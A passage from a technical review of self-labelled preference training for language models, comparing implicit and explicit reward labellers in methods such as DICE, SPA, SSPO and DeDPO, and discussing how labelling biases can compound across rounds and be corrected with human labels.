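Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards do worst on unfamiliar wording, and in self-labelling every output is new. An early mistake can therefore grow. Suppose the first scorer scores outputs that open with an apology too highly. The next policy apologises more often, so more of the new pairs contain apologies, and each round widens the margins in their favour. A falling loss wouldn't reveal the problem, because the model fits its own labels better each round.

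Some evidence suggests that implicit rewards score their own policy's outputs better than this argument implies. Chen and colleagues compared scorers on 500 pairs from DICE's first round, using GPT-4o's choices as the standard. Zephyr's implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of pairs. An explicit reward model trained from the same starting model on the same data agreed on 62.4%, and another explicit model, trained on 555,000 pairs, agreed on 65.6%. But DICE builds its pairs from the outputs with the highest and lowest implicit rewards after the length correction. This selects pairs on which the implicit reward is confident and the other scorers may not be, so the comparison favours the implicit reward.

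Kim, Lee and colleagues changed only the labeller in SPA's second round, starting from a policy with a length-adjusted win rate of 10.6%. Labelling with the implicit reward raised the win rate to 15.1%, while labelling with PairRM, an external reward model, raised it to 13.6%. They suggest that PairRM did worse because it stayed fixed while the policy's outputs changed. The choice of reference model for the implicit reward mattered as much. The win rate was 13.7% when the reference was the previous round's policy instead of the original fine-tuned model, and 12.8% with no reference.

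Other results favour explicit labellers. Labelling with ArmoRM produced a much better policy on AlpacaEval 2 than labelling with the strong-over-weak ratios, but a worse one on Arena-Hard. ArmoRM had also been trained on about a million preference examples. Lin and colleagues likewise got a larger gain from an explicit labeller in their iterative training. None of these experiments trained both labellers on the same 2,000 pairs. Razin and colleagues measured accuracies at that size of 75.2% for the explicit labeller and 64.6% for the implicit one. If those accuracies held here, the explicit labeller would make about 1,000 fewer errors in 10,000 pairs.

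**Mixing in the original pairs.** In DICE's first round, replacing half the self-labelled pairs with original ones raised the win rate by 2.6 points without the length correction, but by only 0.1 with it. The original pairs seem to have helped mainly by counteracting the bias towards length. They may matter more for biases that nobody has identified and corrected. SSPO's gradual shift from labelled to unpaired data also had a small effect. With Mistral and 1% of the pairs, it reached 26.7%, compared with 26.0% for a fixed equal weighting.

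SPA applies label smoothing to the 10% of pairs with the lowest confidence. It measures confidence with an extrapolated model, which moves the policy's token scores further away from the reference's. SPA reached 14.4% without smoothing, 14.7% with smoothing based on the policy's own confidence, and 15.4% with the extrapolated version. These gains are smaller than the differences between random samples of 2,000 labels. Confidence also comes from the same scorer that made the labels, so filtering out low-confidence labels still leaves high-confidence mistakes in the data.

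**Correcting the loss with human labels.** *DeDPO* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels to estimate how wrong the self-labels are. It computes the DPO loss on all pairs with self-labels, then, for the human-labelled pairs, adds the loss under the human label and subtracts the loss under the self-label. With 2,000 human-labelled pairs among 12,000, this difference counts six times, because each human-labelled pair stands for six in the whole set. If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the corrected loss has the same expected value as if people had labelled everything. In tests on image generators, the paper reports results that match and occasionally exceed those from training on fully human-labelled data.

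The correction works only if it is estimated from pairs the scorer did not train on. Razin and colleagues' implicit rewards ranked over 99% of their training pairs correctly, so on those pairs the human labels and self-labels would almost always agree. The correction would then be close to zero even if a third of the new labels were wrong. A team with 2,000 labels could train the scorer on half and use the other half for the correction, but the scorer would then be weaker.
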